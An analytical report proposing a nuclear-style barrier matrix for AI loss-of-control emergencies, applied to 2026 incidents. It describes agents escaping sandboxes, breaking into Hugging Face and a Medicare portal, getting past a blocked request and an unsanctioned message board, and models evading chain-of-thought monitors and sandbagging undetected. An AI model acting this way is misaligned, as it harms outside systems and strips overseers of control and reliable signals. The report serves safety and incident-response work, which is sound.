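In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text, and infers from this that the risk of evasion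 may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

According to Forkast, a news site, a measure of how well the model can control its chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The system card calls the fall in monitorability "substantial", and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the fall appeared at most output lengths.

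The cause is less certain. Forkast blames Astra's "looped" design for making its reasoning less legible. The design passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so more of the computation can take place without appearing as text. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

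OpenAI's general reply is that alignment is "the primary lever" and monitoring is "an additional layer of protection". It reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. Monitors can still use the model's actions and internal activity when its reasoning is uninformative.

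The reply is reasonable, but the two results are hard to separate. A model should receive fewer flags if it behaves better, but also if it gets better at keeping incriminating material out of its reasoning. If the flags in the simulation depended partly on that reasoning, some of the apparent improvement in alignment could be a decline in how well the model can be monitored. In a note added to the system card six days after the release, OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be read alongside the limits of monitoring.

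OpenAI says it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. The reply that alignment can compensate for weaker monitoring is therefore less convincing for a model in training than for a finished one.

Researchers had expected this weakness. A 2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI, Gizmodo notes. To guard against one cause, the September guidelines advise against showing a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score it during training, The Indian Express reports. A model that loses points for writing down a bad plan may learn to stop writing it down while still carrying it out. Trying to strengthen trained behaviour would then damage monitoring.

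### Differences from physical barriers

Unlike fission products, which follow temperature and pressure whether or not anyone is watching, a model can look for gaps in its safeguards. OpenAI makes use of this by having its strongest models try to escape their sandboxes, reach the internet or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The headings of *Securing our frontier model training environment* indicate that the models succeeded at all three, even against hardened environments. Developers can therefore find weak points before an accident exposes them, but safeguards that hold against today's models give little assurance against a more capable one.

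A model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it, which a containment building cannot do during a pressure test. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a test will be graded or monitored "metagaming." In its September guidelines, it asks developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

A gain in one capability can weaken several safeguards at once. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. The skills that help a model escape a sandbox could also help it gain extra permissions, reach stored copies of itself or tamper with the records that monitors use. Cyber capability could therefore be a common cause of safeguard failure, as the loss of electrical power is in a reactor, although no single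 event marks when a model acquires it.

OpenAI expects the same capability to help defenders. It predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, and that this will let monitoring, alignment and security keep pace. This could work, especially if the defending model has different weaknesses from the one it guards. If both come from the same training process, Dung and Mai's concerns about shared failures and collusion also apply to the defence.

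Trained behaviour can also get worse from one version to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI's testing caught the problem, and the company cancelled the release. But a threshold that fitted one model may not fit the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

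Developers sometimes remove a layer on purpose. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the classifiers, or filters, that protect the released product, to measure the model's own refusals. Models in development may also have incomplete safety training. Just as NEI has separate criteria for a cold plant, a matrix for AI would have to state which safeguards should be present at each stage. Switching off a filter for testing is not an emergency, but it leaves one fewer layer if the AI containment then fails.

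Monitoring has no close counterpart among the three nuclear barriers, because it is an instrument as well as a safeguard. It protects people only if a person or an automatic control acts on its alerts. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system surfaces concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to act, as it is in NEI's guidance when a BWR crew cannot determine the water level. The two periods could still add up to an hour, whereas a US plant has 15 minutes to classify an emergency.

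If monitoring fails, the developer loses one safeguard and may also be unable to tell whether the others are working. Before OpenAI expanded its monitoring system in the summer of 2026, the system did not cover every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. In the unmonitored runs, the absence of an alert did not show whether containment was holding.

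## A trial barrier matrix for AI, applied to incidents of 2026

When an AI model escapes its sandbox, its developer has no equivalent of the four nuclear emergency classes. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined this gap for the research organization RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define "loss of control" as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain a general-purpose AI. They found that developers had no common way to escalate such cases, and that there were no clear thresholds for starting an emergency response.

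### Harm scales and response plans

Most existing scales rank incidents by harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores them from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) has three grades of actual harm (incident, serious incident, disaster) and two of potential harm (hazard, serious hazard). China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The paper sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars of damage.

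These scales suit events whose damage people can already count. A nuclear crew that classified emergencies by actual harm would have to wait for the release before classifying one. The OECD's hazard category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone, but a responder would still have to estimate the plausible harm during the event.

Proposals on loss of control address risks further in the future. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts scenarios into three degrees by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes five warning levels. Level 0 applies only if nobody has observed an indicator of loss of control in research, testing or production. The levels are meant for tracking the overall risk, so they would be less useful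 to someone on call at a single company.

Two other proposals come closer to the barrier matrix. The framework summarized in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* lists a few events that call for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm. They include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control by the developer, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. These triggers resemble NEI's event-based initiating conditions. For other incidents, the framework uses a five-level harm scale and a check on whether the incident could spread across borders.

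*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" for each advanced system, and defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If the case includes a claim that a sandbox is secure, an escape would count as an incident even if the model did nothing harmful afterwards. But the definition does not rank incidents.

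In its technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI says it is also working on severity-based escalation triggers. Its examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting past another organization's security controls. The report does not give the severity levels.

A limited search found no scheme that classifies AI emergencies by which safeguards have failed and which still hold.

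### Three AI barriers and the nuclear rule

The table below is this report's own trial matrix, and no developer or regulator uses it. It covers only cases where a model acts outside its authority, because those most resemble a reactor accident.

| AI barrier | Potential loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | An agent looks for a way around a restriction. | An agent carries on after a control has refused it. |
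| Monitoring | Nothing that can alert a person is watching the model's actions. | The run is still going 30 minutes after the first unauthorized action. |
| AI containment | An agent gains access, or opens a channel, that nobody granted it inside the developer's systems. | An agent acts on an outside system without permission. |

In the AI matrix, trained behaviour replaces the fuel cladding, monitoring replaces the reactor coolant system, and AI containment replaces the reactor containment. The nuclear rule applies unchanged. A challenge to either of the first two barriers is an Alert, a challenge to any two barriers is a Site Area Emergency, and the loss of two barriers with a challenge to the third is a General Emergency.

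The thresholds for trained behaviour depend on what an agent tries to do, while those for AI containment depend on what it reaches. The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's own target for pausing an activity when staff cannot rule out a serious alert. An unwatched run counts as a potential loss for the same reason that NEI counts an unknown water level against a plant.

Oddly, under the unchanged rule, a challenge to AI containment alone does not produce an Alert. A sandbox with an open internet connection would therefore not trigger one if the agents inside it were monitored and did not use the connection.

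### Three incidents, three General Emergencies

| Incident | Trained behaviour | Monitoring | AI containment | Class | When OpenAI could have known | When it knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Lost | Lost | Lost | General Emergency | The same day, with live monitoring | By 12 August |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Lost | Lost | Lost | General Emergency | Warning signs from about 26 May | 20 July |
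| Training run, 20 September | Lost | Lost after 30 minutes | Lost | Site Area Emergency, then General Emergency | Within about 15 minutes | About three minutes after the alert |

All three cases involve OpenAI. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed external systems. Those incidents can't be classified from the article because it does not describe the state of the safeguards.

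### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to classify the July attack step by step, using only what OpenAI's staff knew at the time. The attack arose from tests of the models' hacking ability, which OpenAI ran in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July.

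| Date | What staff knew | Trained behaviour | Monitoring | AI containment | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. | Potentially lost | Potentially lost | Lost | Site Area Emergency |
| 27 June | A security alert had led responders to agents that were probing the internal network and leaving each other messages. | Potentially lost | Lost | Potentially lost | Site Area Emergency |
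| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service. | Lost | Lost | Potentially lost | General Emergency |
| 20 July | Agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. | Lost | Lost | Lost | General Emergency |

Monitoring counts as lost on 27 June because the on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders took it offline and closed the weakness they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after a new alert on 19 July about activity in its own systems.

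With this table, staff could have used information they already had to declare a Site Area Emergency more than six weeks before the break-in and a General Emergency six days before it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the same period and failed to act on them. To count the barriers, someone would have had to consider the messages, the network probing and the missing monitoring together.

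The good fit is weak evidence, though, because anyone who writes thresholds after an accident can make them fit it. A fair test would need incidents that nobody had seen when the thresholds were set. The table also covers only when to declare an emergency, so it would not have settled whether the tests could resume on 7 July, after staff had repaired the fault they knew about.

### The Medicare portal

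An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with medical care statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

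The portal refused some of the agent's requests, and the agent found a way past the refusals. It retrieved non-public files and left a small test file on the server. Australia and OpenAI say there is no evidence that it reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Trained behaviour is clearly lost, and so is monitoring, because nobody at OpenAI noticed. AI containment is harder to judge because the agent's task involved research on the internet, so it could reach the portal without escaping from anything. The trial table lists this barrier as lost because the agent acted on an outside system without permission. A developer that considered open web access normal for this run might count only two barriers as lost, which would make the incident a Site Area Emergency.

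In practice, nobody would have declared anything in June. OpenAI's security team recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, during a review of past runs. The agent had finished long before then. A plant that relied on coolant samples alone would also declare late, but by hours instead of weeks.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. It emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

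### The training run of 20 September

In its safety case, OpenAI assumed that this run would have no live internet access and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to get it. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account, in which an agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post and its search tool returned nothing useful. The agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but a control blocked the request. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and sent the chatbot a test question, followed by 18 more. Four of those 18 asked for ways to get wider access to the web.

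OpenAI's first assumption failed and its second held, since a reviewer looked at the alert within about 18 minutes. But the automatic shutdown did not work, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reports. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

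Under the trial table, the event becomes a Site Area Emergency as soon as the chatbot receives a question, with two barriers lost and monitoring intact. If the 30 minutes start at that point, the reviewer would have had about 12 minutes to stop the run before monitoring also counted as lost. The event would then have been a General Emergency for more than two hours. Of the three incidents, this one shows the clearest use for the table, because staff had the alert but no rule for interpreting it.

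OpenAI says its training signal had correctly penalized the agent's behaviour. The trained-behaviour barrier can therefore fail even during a training run that penalizes the behaviour.

### How well the table ranks them

The three incidents had very different consequences. At Hugging Face, agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. At Medicare, the agent saw aggregate statistics and file names. In the September incident, a chatbot received some questions. A scheme that gives all three the same class would not help a government decide which to deal with first.

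A milder case also ranks high on the scale. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in April 2026, OpenAI told a group of agents to complete a workbook using only local files, and one of them uploaded the files to the public internet so that the others could reach them. The agent bypassed a restriction and used an outside system without permission. That challenges two barriers, so the event is at least a Site Area Emergency.

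The reason is that the AI barriers are closely linked. If a model succeeds in acting on an outside system without authority, its trained behaviour and its AI containment have both been challenged, almost by definition. Only monitoring can still vary, so the difference between a Site Area Emergency and a General Emergency depends on how fast the developer responds. Response speed is worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to the danger. In a reactor, a pipe can break while the cladding stays sound, so the number of barriers affected is more informative.

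Only failed attempts count as Alerts, but a developer running thousands of agents could have enough of them to be at Alert all year, whereas Alerts at US nuclear plants are rare. OpenAI found that agents' out-of-bounds probing increased over part of a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July attack. Impossible tasks seem to encourage this probing. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

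The top class may not be wrong for an event with little harm. A nuclear plant is supposed to declare a General Emergency before a release, so some declarations should turn out to have been unnecessary. The nuclear field deals with this by using a second scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, to tell the public how serious an event was. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* lists a near accident with no safety provisions remaining at level 3 of 7. An AI developer could likewise respond according to the barrier count and publish a harm rating later. The September case still lacks any measure of how bad it could have become.

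### A ceiling based on capability

For a reactor, that measure is the source term. The highest emergency level NEI allows for a permanently defueled plant, where no fuel will return to the reactor, is an Alert, because the remaining material cannot produce a dose that calls for protective action off site. The equivalent for AI would be what the model could do if every safeguard failed.

Developers already sort their models by capability, and AIGI (2025), a governance group at Oxford University, discusses how safeguards should correspond to such risk tiers. The same tiers could cap the emergency class. A model that can do little damage might never go above an Alert, an intermediate one might stop at a Site Area Emergency, and only a model its developer rates "Critical" could reach a General Emergency.

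The ceiling could rank incidents in the wrong order. The Hugging Face attack was the most damaging of the three, but the ceiling would have kept it at a Site Area Emergency because the two models involved came before Astra, the first model OpenAI rated as Critical. If the September run involved a model rated Critical, its questions to a chatbot would have ranked above the Hugging Face break-in.

One fault is that the rating describes a single model, while a large group of agents carried out the attack and shared what they found. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be unusually persistent and gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow. A source term depends on the amount of fuel in the core as well as the type. Similarly, a capability ceiling would have to account for the number of agents, their tools and their computing time.

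The other fault is timing. The agents escaped during the tests that measure how dangerous a model is, before OpenAI had the result. A model should therefore have no ceiling until its testing is finished.

A model's capability also doesn't show what it is inclined to do. After the attack, METR called for inquiries into whether an agent would have been willing to go further in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, which is too slow for assigning an emergency class.

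### Tests with the safeguards off

The July tests ran without the filters that protect OpenAI's products, because they were meant to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating "under reduced safeguards". OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses for its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

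NEI does not apply its barrier matrix to a cold plant whose reactor vessel may be open for refuelling. The trial table fits a capability test badly for a similar reason, because an agent whose task is to break into a system is supposed to look for a way around restrictions. The network probing that on-call staff saw on 27 June happened during a hacking test, which may be why it did not alarm them.

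A table for such tests could drop trained behaviour and depend on AI containment. A test could start only with live monitoring and a working stop button. Unauthorized access anywhere in the developer's own systems would be a Site Area Emergency, and any unauthorized contact with the outside would be a General Emergency. Under these rules, the discovery of 27 June would have been in the same class as in the first table, but for a simpler reason and with less room for argument about what the agents were meant to be doing.

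The drawback is that the exception could apply most of the time. A cold nuclear plant is out of service for a limited time, but a large AI developer is always training or testing something, and all three incidents happened in training or evaluation. Staff might also be tempted to choose the more lenient of the two tables, so the developer would have to decide which mode applies before each run.

### Adopt it now, wait, or keep it internal

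The argument for adopting a matrix now is that a false alarm would do little harm. An unnecessary evacuation can injure people, whereas an unnecessary General Emergency at an AI developer would stop some runs, cut network connections and call staff in at night. After the September incident, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, which is expensive but reversible and hurts nobody. If false alarms do so much less harm than a missed attack, rough thresholds are good enough to start with. Developers can improve them with experience, as NEI has done with its own scheme, now in its seventh revision.

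Supporters can add that one of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the July attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. A common scale would also help people who are notified of an incident judge how urgent it is. Australian officials got an email about a "security vulnerability" with nothing to show its urgency. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggests requiring outside inquiries once an incident passes a preset severity, and a public matrix could supply that threshold.

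Critics can reply that nobody knows what these thresholds mean. Many nuclear thresholds are based on calculations, but no comparable figure exists for the chance that an escaped agent causes serious harm. The 30-minute limit in the trial table is one company's target for its staff. The Medicare breach could be either a Site Area Emergency or a General Emergency, depending on how one defines containment for an agent with web access. Nuclear terms would make these guesses seem better founded than they are. Officials notified of three General Emergencies in four months, none of which seriously harmed the public, might also ignore the fourth.

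They can also ask what the classes are for. If the right response to any escape is to stop the run, a single rule requiring that would be faster than a table. In September it would have saved more than two hours. But that rule wouldn't cover other decisions, such as whether to pause similar runs, whom to wake and whom to warn outside the company. OpenAI had to make all of these decisions in 2026, and it made some of them late.

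Internal use avoids many of the critics' objections. The failures of late June and early July were failures to pass information up within OpenAI. On-call staff with a short table could have passed it up without anyone outside having to understand the classes. A developer could adjust the thresholds for every new model and count false alarms for a year before deciding whether the classes meant anything. Outsiders would also have trouble checking a public declaration. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days in total at OpenAI's offices to examine the July attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

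On the evidence from 2026, this is the easiest of the three positions to defend, but it does nothing for people outside the company. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach internally four weeks before it told Australia. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI also publicly disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites only after researchers found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

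OpenAI's new rules for public disclosure only partly address this. They sort cases by how much investigation they need, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but sets no fixed timetable for complex ones. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack would have been in the complex group. The most serious cases can therefore take the longest to reach the public, whereas at a nuclear plant a higher emergency class brings in outside authorities sooner.

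An internal matrix would need a separate rule for warning outsiders, which could be adopted before the classes are calibrated. The rule could depend only on whether an agent has acted on somebody else's system without permission, which a developer can usually establish from its own records. By 12 August, OpenAI knew that this had happened with the Medicare portal.
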